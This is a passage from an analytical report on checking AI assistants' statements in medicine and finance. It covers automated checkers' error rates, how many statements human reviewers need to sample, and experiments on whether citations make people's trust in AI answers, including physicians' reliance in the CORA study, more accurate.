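HallOumi's verdicts matched people's judgements on 81 of the 100 statements. HallOumi was too strict, passing 51 of the 67 statements that people considered supported (76%). It also passed 3 of the 33 that people considered unsupported (9%). If s is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should pass 0.76s + 0.09(1 − s) of all statements. It passed 47.1% in the full study, and solving for s with unrounded figures gives a corrected rate of 56.7%. The confidence interval is wide partly because the correction depends on only 100 human judgements.

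A checker with these error rates would be harder to use on an assistant that rarely makes unsupported statements. Suppose 10 of 1,000 statements are unsupported. The checker would flag about 9 of those 10, along with about 236 of the 990 supported ones. A reviewer would read only 245 statements instead of 1,000, but 96% of the flags would be false alarms, and people who see that many may stop taking the flags seriously.

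Developers often compare how well a checker agrees with people to how well people agree with each other. To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from the summaries of 100 patients, with three clinicians labelling each one. On simple claims from model-written summaries, the clinicians agreed with each other 88.5% of the time, and the best version of VeriFact agreed with their consensus 88.8% of the time. On whole sentences, the figures were 84.7% and 92.7%.

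Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact performs at least as well as an average clinician, but the comparison favours VeriFact. A consensus of clinicians removes some individual mistakes, so a single clinician would probably agree with it more often than with another clinician. Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well a checker finds rare errors. If the record supported 90% of statements, a checker that labelled everything "supported" would score 90% without finding any of the unsupported statements.

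The clinicians themselves often disagreed about the claims that matter most, those that may be unsupported. For claims from model-written summaries that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported", agreement was only 34%. This is partly because the selection leaves out every claim that all three considered supported. But agreement was also low on a measure that adjusts for chance, at 0.09. Software is unlikely to find unsupported claims reliably if the clinicians who set the standard disagree about which claims are unsupported.

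Models do less well at spotting omissions. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians labelled possible omissions from hospital summaries. Their agreement with each other was 0.647, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5-mini's agreement with the two clinicians was 0.454 and 0.414. In finance, Long and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores for answers with those of human experts. The correlation was 0.812 for accuracy but 0.630 for whether the filings supported the claims.

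Some developers use a second model to check the first model's output. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with an automated evaluation system on 88.0% of 797 decisions about whether a patient's record supported a fact. According to the paper, such agreement complements validation by clinicians but doesn't replace it. Two models can agree because they make the same mistake.

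### Errors that checkers share with the assistant

The risk of a shared mistake is greatest when the same model writes the text and checks it. In the VeriFact study, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims. Giving the model different instructions for each task doesn't change its medical knowledge. Using a different model as the judge helps, but that model can make mistakes too. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* tested six models as judges of radiology summaries and found that all of them agreed rather poorly with radiologists about hallucinations. The judges missed some invented details and reported hallucinations where there were none.

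A checker can also miss what the assistant missed if it receives only the text the assistant quoted. Given a single line from a filing, it can't tell that the column heading is 2024 or that a note at the top of the page reads "in thousands". Nandula suggests requiring the model to quote the heading and the unit as well, so that software can check how they relate to the figure.

Errors in the source are harder to catch. VeriFact treats everything in the patient's record as true, though clinicians sometimes copy outdated information into new notes. Suppose an old note gives the apixaban patient's weight as 58 kg instead of 71 kg. The assistant might say that the patient meets all three criteria for the lower dose, and the checker could find the same note and confirm the claim.

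Checks that don't rely on another reading of the same text avoid some of these problems. A bank could compare the debt and cash figures with the filing's XBRL tags and recalculate the ratio. A person would then need to check only adjusted EBITDA, which isn't tagged.

### How many statements should a person check?

A hospital or bank can also have people check a random sample of statements. If a share p of all statements contains an error, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of meeting at least one error:

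n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Error rate (p) | Statements to check (n) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A few minutes of checking would therefore be enough to show that an assistant is as unreliable as GPT-4o was in SourceCheckup, but finding a good assistant's rare errors takes days.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so that one wrong statement doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong, but real errors often cluster. In SourceCheckup, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support, yet slightly more than half of its answers were fully supported. If errors were independent, only 49% of two-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7 × 0.7), and a smaller share of longer ones.

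Clustering matters if the reviewer checks whole documents. Suppose a bank has 100 credit memos of 20 statements each, and the assistant misread the units in five of the filings, making every statement in those five memos wrong. The error rate is 5%. A reviewer who reads three random memos checks 60 statements, more than the formula requires, but has an 86% chance of missing all five bad memos:

(95/100) × (94/99) × (93/98) ≈ 0.86

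Drawing 59 statements at random from all 2,000 largely solves this problem, but the reviewer then has to open many more filings. The reviewer also has to recognise the errors. If they notice only 80% of them, a 5% error rate is as hard to detect as a 4% rate would be for a reviewer who notices every error, and the sample has to grow from 59 to 74 statements to compensate.

If the bank checks 59 statements and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. But an assistant with a 2% error rate would still produce a sample of 59 correct statements about 30% of the time, and it would make about 200 errors a month if it wrote 10,000 statements. The result applies only to the model version, documents and kinds of question in the sample, so the bank should test again after a major update.

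To look for omissions, a hospital would have to sample patients instead of statements. For each patient, a pharmacist could read the chart and list everything that affects the apixaban dose before opening the assistant's suggestion.

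## Do citations make the public's trust more accurate?

Citations usually raise the public's trust in AI-generated answers, but they make that trust more accurate only under some conditions. In one experiment that measured behavior, links to real and relevant web pages reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. In two others, people reported more trust in answers with links even when the links were wrong or irrelevant. Outside experiments, most people don't open the links.

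### Trust in answers with irrelevant links

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online and had each of them ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some of the participants shown citations got pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while the others got random pages from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the moon might cite a page about dog breeds.

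Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. Trust was about 0.4 points higher with citations than without, a small difference of less than a fifth of the ratings' standard deviation.

The researchers estimated that having citations added 0.394 points and that random citations took away 0.268. The net effect of random citations is therefore:

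0.394 − 0.268 ≈ 0.13

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, but they report no test of whether the net effect of random citations differs from zero. They also treat each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, provide better evidence for the same conclusion. They ran a preregistered experiment (they published their plan before collecting the data) on a large, representative US sample. Reference links significantly increased trust in AI search results, even when the links were incorrect or invented.

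Li and Aral also tested highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in its statements. The highlighting made people less willing to trust and share the information, whether the confidence was high or low. Well-calibrated readers would have trusted the high-confidence statements more and the low-confidence ones less. The highlighting may have reminded people that the AI could be wrong without helping them work out where.

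### Does checking a citation lower trust?

Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked when a participant moved the mouse over its number, which displayed the page's web address. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and they trusted those answers less.

Participants chose which citations to check, so this is not a randomised effect. Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood pressure tablets, doubts the answer, looks at the address and gives a rating of 5. The doubt led to the check, and the rating might have been 5 anyway. Another person might have planned to give an 8, then lowered it to 5 after seeing an irrelevant address. The data would look the same in both cases. A difficult question could also lead to both more checking and lower trust.

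The researchers expected distrust to prompt checking, and one of their analyses uses trust to predict checking. To measure how checking affects trust, they would have had to randomize which answers people checked, for example by automatically displaying the address for half the answers.

The researchers randomly assigned the number of citations, so they could measure its effect on checking. Of the participants who saw five citations per answer, 58% checked at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Some of this difference may come from participants touching a citation number with the mouse by accident, which is more likely with five numbers than with one.

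### When average trust rises and calibration worsens

Ding and colleagues did not compare trust in correct answers with trust in wrong ones, so their result doesn't show whether citations made trust more accurate. Average trust can rise while calibration gets worse. The table gives hypothetical trust ratings for a woman who asks an assistant ten health questions and gets seven correct answers and three wrong ones.

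| | Without citations | With citations |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven correct answers | 7 | 7.5 |
| Each of the three wrong answers | 5 | 7 |
| Average of all ten | 6.4 | 7.35 |
| Gap between correct and wrong | 2 | 0.5 |

Citations raise her average trust by almost a point, but the gap between her trust in correct answers and her trust in wrong ones shrinks from 2 points to 0.5. If she acts on every answer she rates 6 or higher, she rejects all three wrong answers when they have no citations and follows all three when they do. A survey that measured only her trust in the assistant would show an improvement.

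### Reliance on right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured reliance directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 US adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw a prepared response from a fictional assistant, which was right half the time, and then gave their own answer.

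Each participant answered eight questions, one for each combination of a right or wrong answer from the model, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The explanations gave supporting details but did not describe how the model reached its answer. The links came from the search engine Perplexity, and the researchers found them all to be real and relevant.

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last column shows the share of participants' own answers that were correct, averaged over Theta's right and wrong answers.

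| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Participants' answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links without explanations increased agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, but the researchers don't report a significant effect for right answers alone.

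Participants who saw only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Links reversed the pattern, but participants with links alone still got only 52.6% of answers right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The best format also depends on how often the assistant is right. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people's behaviour stayed the same, they would answer 69% of questions correctly with links alone (0.9 × 73.4 + 0.1 × 31.8) and 74% with links and an explanation. Someone who accepted every answer without looking would get 90%. Adding the explanation improves accuracy only if Theta is right more than about 57% of the time. This measure gives equal weight to rejecting good advice and following bad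 advice, although in medicine following bad advice may do much more harm.

Links probably reduced agreement with wrong answers for two reasons. In their written comments, 45 participants said they had disagreed with Theta when the linked pages contradicted it. But 29 said they had disagreed because a response had no links, and one called the lack of links "a red flag". Each participant saw some responses with links and some without, so missing links were easy to notice. That contrast would disappear in a product that adds links to every answer.

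People could sometimes find an error without opening a source, because three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of these contradictory responses, compared with 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones.

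### Linking a figure to its calculation

A web page can't show how an assistant calculated a new figure. The chatbot in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore links each figure in an answer to the steps and results that produced it, called its analytic provenance. The chatbot analyses clickstreams, records of what visitors do on a website.

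The chatbot analyzes data using a fixed set of operations, such as selecting visitors from one country or calculating an average. These operations build a table whose cells each store a result and the steps that produced it. When the chatbot writes its answer, it tags each figure with the identifier of the cell it came from. Users can hover over a figure to see the steps in a panel, without reading code. The language model chooses the identifiers, so it could still tag a figure with the wrong cell.

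In one example, the chatbot reports that 31.3% of South African mobile users abandon their purchase between the cart and the checkout. The panel shows that 67.3% of these visitors put something in their cart and 36% reached the checkout, so 31.3% is a share of all visitors. As a share of those who had filled a cart, it would be:

31.3 / 67.3 ≈ 47%

Both percentages are correct, but a shop owner who mistook the first for the second would underestimate the problem. The debt ratio is similarly ambiguous about EBITDA.

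Law and colleagues tested the panels in two online experiments. Each had 90 participants whose work involved data analysis, though some had never programmed. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups of 30, which saw statements with citation panels, with program code and its output, or with no explanation. Participants rated each statement's accuracy from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). All ten statements were correct in the first experiment, and four of the ten were wrong in the second.

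| Statements | No explanation | Program code | Citation panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, ten correct | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Second experiment, six correct | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Second experiment, four wrong | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

Code and citations both raised ratings of correct statements, with no significant difference between them. The difference was large for wrong statements, where people with citations recognised most of the errors, people with code were undecided on average, and people with no explanation rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the correct ones.

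We can't attribute the whole effect to the citations, because the interface also marked the errors in red. One statement claimed that the United States had over 2,000 times as many sessions as Colombia, when the true figure was 1,844. The citation group saw the claim and the conflicting number highlighted, while the code group had to find the conflict in the program's output. No group saw citations without the red marks, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

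The marks were also always correct. In real use, a second AI agent would add them after checking the first one's claims, and it could raise false alarms, as the checker for Google's AI Overviews did.

The second experiment also shows why an overall trust rating can mislead. Participants rated the chatbot's general reliability at 0.77 with citations, 1.37 with no explanation and 1.80 with code. The citations group gave the lowest rating even though it was best at telling correct statements from incorrect ones. Its low rating makes sense because the chatbot got four statements in ten wrong. The difference between citations and code was statistically significant, but the difference between citations and no explanation was not.

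### Why the results differ

The three experiments in the table differ in what participants could check and in what the researchers measured.

| Study | Evidence | How participants could see it | Whether it could expose an error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Relevant or random web pages | Moving the mouse over a number displayed the address | An address could show that a page was off topic, but not that an answer was wrong | Stated trust |
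| Kim and colleagues | Real, relevant web pages | Clicking a link opened the page | Often, because each question had one correct answer | Participants' own answers |
| Law and colleagues | Steps of the calculation | Already open beside the statement | Yes, with the conflict marked in red | Perceived accuracy |

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how well Theta's response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Adding links to a bare answer raised this rating from 2.58 to 4.45 when Theta was right, and from 2.81 to 3.90 when it was wrong. Links made wrong answers look better justified, which is consistent with the other studies' results on stated trust, even though participants followed those answers less often. A researcher with only the ratings might have concluded that links made people more gullible.

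*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes features that make an answer easier to verify from those that make it seem more authoritative or complete. A link can do both. Readers who open it can discover a mistake if the page contains the relevant fact, but readers who never open it see only a sign of authority, which a random link provides about as well as a relevant one.

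In real products, the cited page often doesn't support the claim, as the support rates for Google's health overviews showed. A page that repeats the assistant's mistake would be worse, because checking it would make the reader more confident in the mistake. Kim and colleagues tested only good sources, and they warn that their result may not hold for poor or invented ones.

The effect of citations on trust also depends on the task. A reader can find Brazil's population on one page, but a decision about whether to change a medicine may depend on several pages and on facts about the patient that none of them contain.

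### How often do people open the links?

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits to those pages.

They also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was an overview (8% of visits) than when there was none (15%), and ended their browsing session more often (26% compared with 16%). These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the search and for differences between people. But the study was observational, so it can't show that overviews caused the differences. For example, simple questions may tend to produce an overview and also need no further reading.

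The 1% figure probably misses some clicks, because the researchers counted only the first three cited links. They also collected the search pages in April, after the browsing took place, so some overviews may have cited different sources by then. People can also check an answer without using its links, so *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on ways of showing a model's uncertainty, recorded participants' own internet searches as well as whether they followed the model's links.

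People open links much more often in experiments. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants clicked at least one link in 26% of the tasks that included links. The rate was 64% in an earlier part of the same project, where 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Explaining their reasoning to a researcher may have made them more careful than they would be at home.

People also differed widely in how often they clicked. In the main experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, while 45 did so in all four tasks that offered one. A designer who sees only the average click rate of 26% could wrongly conclude that everyone checks about a quarter of the answers.

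If links reduce errors mainly because people read the linked pages, experiments with high click rates will overstate the benefit in ordinary searches. Links make an answer look more authoritative whether or not people click them, so that effect could be just as strong in ordinary searches.

### What does checking cost?

Kim and colleagues also found that when a response had no explanation, adding links increased the average time people took by 11 seconds for right answers and 30 seconds for wrong ones. Participants who opened a link spent 2.11 minutes on the question, compared with 1.08 minutes for those who had links but didn't open any.

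People who opened a link also did better. When Theta was wrong, most of their answers were still incorrect even with a relevant page open, but 37.0% were correct, compared with 24.2% for people who left the links closed. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. Participants chose whether to click, as they chose whether to check in the study by Ding and colleagues, so part of the difference may be because the people who clicked were more careful.

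Suppose nonetheless that clicking caused the whole difference, and that someone asks 100 questions of an assistant that gets 95 right. Opening a link every time would take an extra 103 minutes. The expected gains are:

- **Wrong answers caught:** 5 × (0.370 − 0.242) ≈ 0.6
- **Right answers no longer rejected:** 95 × (0.817 − 0.748) ≈ 6.6

Nearly two hours of checking would therefore catch, on average, fewer than one of the five mistakes. Most of the benefit would be reassurance about answers that were already right. Checking would be far more efficient if people could tell which answers, or which parts of a long answer, needed it.

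*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that picks out uncertain passages in a long answer, ranks them by how much attention they deserve, and gives the reader background and options for what to do next on each one. In a test with 18 people who could check only part of an answer, participants used their effort more efficiently and reported a lower workload than with an interface that only showed confidence cues. The sample was small, and participants had been asked to check the text, unlike most people reading an answer at home.

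Simpler changes might encourage people to check without being told to. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting the links or placing them above the explanation. In their experiment, people clicked slightly less often when a response included an explanation, although the evidence was weak. They did not test the new layouts, so it is unclear whether more people would click or how much time it would take.

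Checking tools also help only if people use them. *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026) observed 16 academics, and none of those who used Google's Gemini used its function for double-checking answers against web sources. Time pressure makes people more likely to ignore such tools. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that sets the claims in an answer about research papers beside the evidence for them. Participants had about twenty minutes for their tasks, and more than half said lack of time kept them from using the interface properly. One admitted to relying on the AI more than they would have with more time to check.

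## How do professionals use citations when they decide?

Professionals who see a cited answer correct many of their own mistakes, but a citation that seems to support a wrong answer can also persuade them to give up a right one. The most direct evidence is a 2026 experiment with 46 physicians working in dermatology. No published experiment appears to have tested this on auditors, analysts or loan officers, so banks have to rely on studies of related questions.

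### The CORA experiment

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a RAG system called CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant). It searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and the model Llama-4 Scout chose the answer. The physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. For every question, the physician:

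1. chose an answer unaided
2. saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, and rated whether each passage supported that answer
3. kept or changed the original answer

The researchers asked the physicians to rate support separately from whether they thought CORA was right. They highlighted the sentences relevant to the question and hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge the text and not the reputation of its source. The invitations did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

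Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The table shows how individual answers changed.

| | Correct after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct unaided | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong unaided | 110 | 105 |

Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. They judged 60.6% of the cited sources supportive, and for 80.2% of the questions, most of the physicians found at least one supportive source. CORA answered 92.9% of those questions correctly, compared with 65.8% of the others. Perceived support was therefore useful for judging whether an answer was correct, but not safe to rely on. The percentages imply that CORA got 24 of the 192 questions wrong, and that 11 of those wrong answers had a citation that most of the physicians judged supportive.

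### Two reliance rates

The rise in accuracy combines two behaviours, taking good advice and refusing bad advice. To separate them, Chanda and colleagues calculated two rates, using only decisions where either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both:

Adoption rate = wrong answers changed to CORA's correct one / wrong answers where CORA was right

Resistance rate = correct answers kept / correct answers where CORA was wrong

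The researchers call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Ideally, both would be 100%. The physicians adopted correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%). The rates differed greatly depending on whether the physician thought a citation supported CORA's answer. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
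|---|---|---|
| Adoption of correct advice | 93/121 = 76.9% (67.8% to 84.9%) | 17/50 = 34.0% (20.8% to 47.7%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 8/23 = 34.8% (17.2% to 52.6%) | 23/25 = 92.0% (79.2% to 100%) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when no citation did.

Chanda and colleagues think physicians had trouble telling a passage on the right topic from one that establishes the answer. The apixaban label could cause the same trouble. Suppose a patient is 78, weighs 71 kg and has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL. The patient meets only one of the three criteria for dose reduction, so the doctor correctly chooses 5 mg. The assistant then suggests 2.5 mg and cites the label's sentence on dose reduction. Because that sentence is about the right drug and contains the suggested dose, a doctor in a hurry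 may accept the lower dose without recounting the criteria.

### Was it reasonable to defer to CORA?

Chanda and colleagues argue that a citation that is merely on topic may be more dangerous than no support, because it makes a wrong answer look verifiable. But in their data, deferring to CORA was usually the right choice. Among the 144 disagreements where one side was right and a citation seemed supportive, CORA was right in 121 (84%). Even when no citation seemed supportive, it was right in 50 of 75 (67%).

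The same counts show how the physicians would have done if they had followed a fixed rule.

| Rule | Correct answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep the unaided answer | 521 | 70.8% |
| What the physicians did | 608 | 82.6% |
| Follow CORA only when a citation seems supportive | 619 | 84.1% |
| Always follow CORA | 644 | 87.5% |

The physicians were less accurate than CORA mostly because they turned down good advice. In 61 cases they did not adopt its correct answer, and in 23 they gave up a correct answer of their own without good reason. CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases, and in the other six the physician apparently abandoned an answer that CORA had also given.

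A hospital can't conclude that its doctors should accept everything. The 87.5% applies only to questions for which the system judged that it had found enough evidence, and the researchers left out the rest, which made up more than half of their original set. Switching to a wrong treatment may also do more harm than missing a chance to correct an error, since the missed chance leaves the patient no worse off than they would have been without the assistant.

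*AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials, published in 2024, 2025 and 2026, in which physicians working with a language model that gave no citations also did not reliably outperform the model alone.

### Did the citations cause the change?

The researchers did not randomise perceived support. Each physician judged whether a passage was supportive after seeing CORA's answer, so the decision may have shaped that judgement instead of the reverse. For example, a physician might hesitate between two diagnoses and pick the right one, then switch as soon as CORA gives the other, and only afterwards read the passage, generously. A colleague who is certain of the right diagnosis might read the same passage critically and rate it as unsupportive. The table of reliance rates would look the same even if the passage had not influenced either physician's decision.

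No group saw CORA's answer without citations, so the experiment can't show how much of the 11.8-point gain came from the passages. Some of it may have come from the answer alone or from a second look at the question. The experiment also had no group that used ordinary guidelines or a search engine.

The passages may have contributed little to CORA's own answers. In a separate test on 2,207 exam questions, retrieval raised Llama 4's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, which suggests that the model could answer most of them from memory. The gain was 10.9 points on questions based on case reports published after the model's training. Those questions are more like the unusual cases a doctor might ask an assistant about, but the physicians did not see them.

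The resistance rates are based on very few decisions. If three more physicians had kept their answers, the rate with a supportive citation would have been 11/23, or 48%, instead of 35%. Chance is still unlikely to explain all of the difference from 92%.

Examination questions have one correct option, and CORA returned only the letter of its choice, without reasoning. Both conditions are seldom met in a clinic. The physicians also had to rate every source before they could continue, whereas most people in ordinary use never open one. This could make the results better than in practice, because physicians who read the sources should find more mistakes, or worse, because they also see every misleading passage.

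A passage can support a false statement, so Chanda and colleagues go too far when they state that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. For example, an old guideline may recommend a treatment that doctors have since abandoned, and a physician who rates it as supportive has read it correctly. Some of the 15 reversals could therefore reflect a poor source, or even a mistake in the answer key, rather than poor reading. The researchers propose an experiment that would settle much of this. It would show both correct and incorrect answers under four conditions: with supporting passages, with passages that only match the topic, with contradictory passages, and with no passages.

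### Explanations and clinicians' accuracy

An earlier experiment did randomise what clinicians saw, though it used explanations of images instead of citations. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 hospital clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure with a model's estimates of the likely causes. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation in the form of a heatmap of the chest X-ray areas the model had used. The researchers deliberately biased the model in half of the cases that included its estimates.

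| Model | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

All changes are from a baseline of 73.0%. With the biased model, explanations reduced the damage by about 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The explanations may therefore have helped modestly, but they clearly did not solve the problem. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) describes a model that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia, and clinicians still followed the model.

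Citations ought to be a better safeguard than heatmaps, because a doctor can read a cited passage but needs some idea of how a model works to interpret a heatmap. The 15 reversals in the CORA study are one reason to doubt that readable evidence is enough. Another is the finding by Umerenkov and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

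Experience only partly protects readers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers good reason to trust the later ones.

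### Sources and clinicians' trust

Several recent experiments measured whether clinicians trust an AI assistant more when it shows its sources. In a randomised study of 356 clinicians, Adams, Marx and colleagues split treatment recommendations into separate claims and linked each one to a guideline. The share of clinicians who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%, but these ratings don't show whether the recommendations deserved that trust.

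In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a RAG system that shows a preview of each source. They preferred UroBot and considered its sources easier to verify (84% against 35%). But they also judged more of its recommendations correct (73% against 50%), so their greater trust may have been justified. The comparison can't separate the effect of the previews from the effect of a better system.

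*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compares physicians' trust in AI output with whether that output was correct. Physicians saw either a record of the tools a system had used or another system's plain written reasoning. With the plain reasoning, 27.4% of the relevant judgements were over-reliance and 52.9% were rejections of correct output. The two kinds of error combined were significantly less common with the tool records. Here too the systems themselves differed, so the records may not explain the whole difference.

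In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024), physicians used a decision tool for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma and reviewed disclosures about the quality of its model, including how it was validated. The disclosures made the physicians consider the model more reliable, yet most could not describe the validation procedures they had just reviewed.

### Wrong advice from language models

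*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

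Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. If it came entirely from those three cases, the difference in scores on them would be about 28 points.

The 14-point difference includes both the harm done by bad advice and the benefit of good advice, because the comparison group received good advice on the same three cases. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects. All the physicians in the trial had received the training, so the trial shows that trained physicians remained vulnerable to bad advice, but not how much the training helped.

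A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning system on 72 physicians trained in AI. Three of the six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 again contained planted errors. The treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating based on the average from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

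The traffic light showed physicians how likely the answer was to be right, which a citation does not. It also showed them where to spend their effort. But the light would still be green if the three rating models shared ChatGPT's mistake. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either one might account for the gain.

Written cases with planted errors may exaggerate the problem, because real assistants are seldom wrong half the time and real doctors can examine the patient. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other physicians, and it did little better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about automation bias, since a physician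 can accept a wrong suggestion and write it up in their own words.

### Showing the evidence claim by claim

A natural response to misleading citations is to make them more precise. *PaperTrail*, the interface from the previous section, sets claims beside their evidence. It also marks unsupported claims and lists claims in the source papers that the answer left out. A hospital version might show the doctor that itraconazole is in the chart but missing from the answer.

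In the experiment, 26 NASA researchers edited two texts of about 300 words that a language model had written about papers on Mars exploration. Each researcher used PaperTrail for one text and ordinary source citations for the other. The team measured reliance by how little of the text a researcher changed:

Reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced / words in the longer version)

The formula excludes common words such as "the". If a draft has 150 remaining words and a researcher replaces 30 of them, reliance is 1 − 30/150 = 0.8.

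| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability were significantly lower with PaperTrail than with ordinary citations, but reliance did not change. With ordinary citations, the researchers who trusted the model more also edited less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation fell to 0.06. The shortage of time described in the previous section is one likely reason people became more sceptical without acting on it. The system was also slow, and some participants found its panels cluttered on a laptop.

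The reliance score can't show whether anyone made a good decision. A researcher who checks every claim, finds no errors and leaves the text unchanged gets the same score as one who never reads it. The team did not assess the quality of the edited texts, and acknowledges that some participants may have left sentences unchanged because they expected PaperTrail to warn them of problems. It also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because they rushed and others because the slow system kept them from engaging.

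### Auditors, bankers and loan officers

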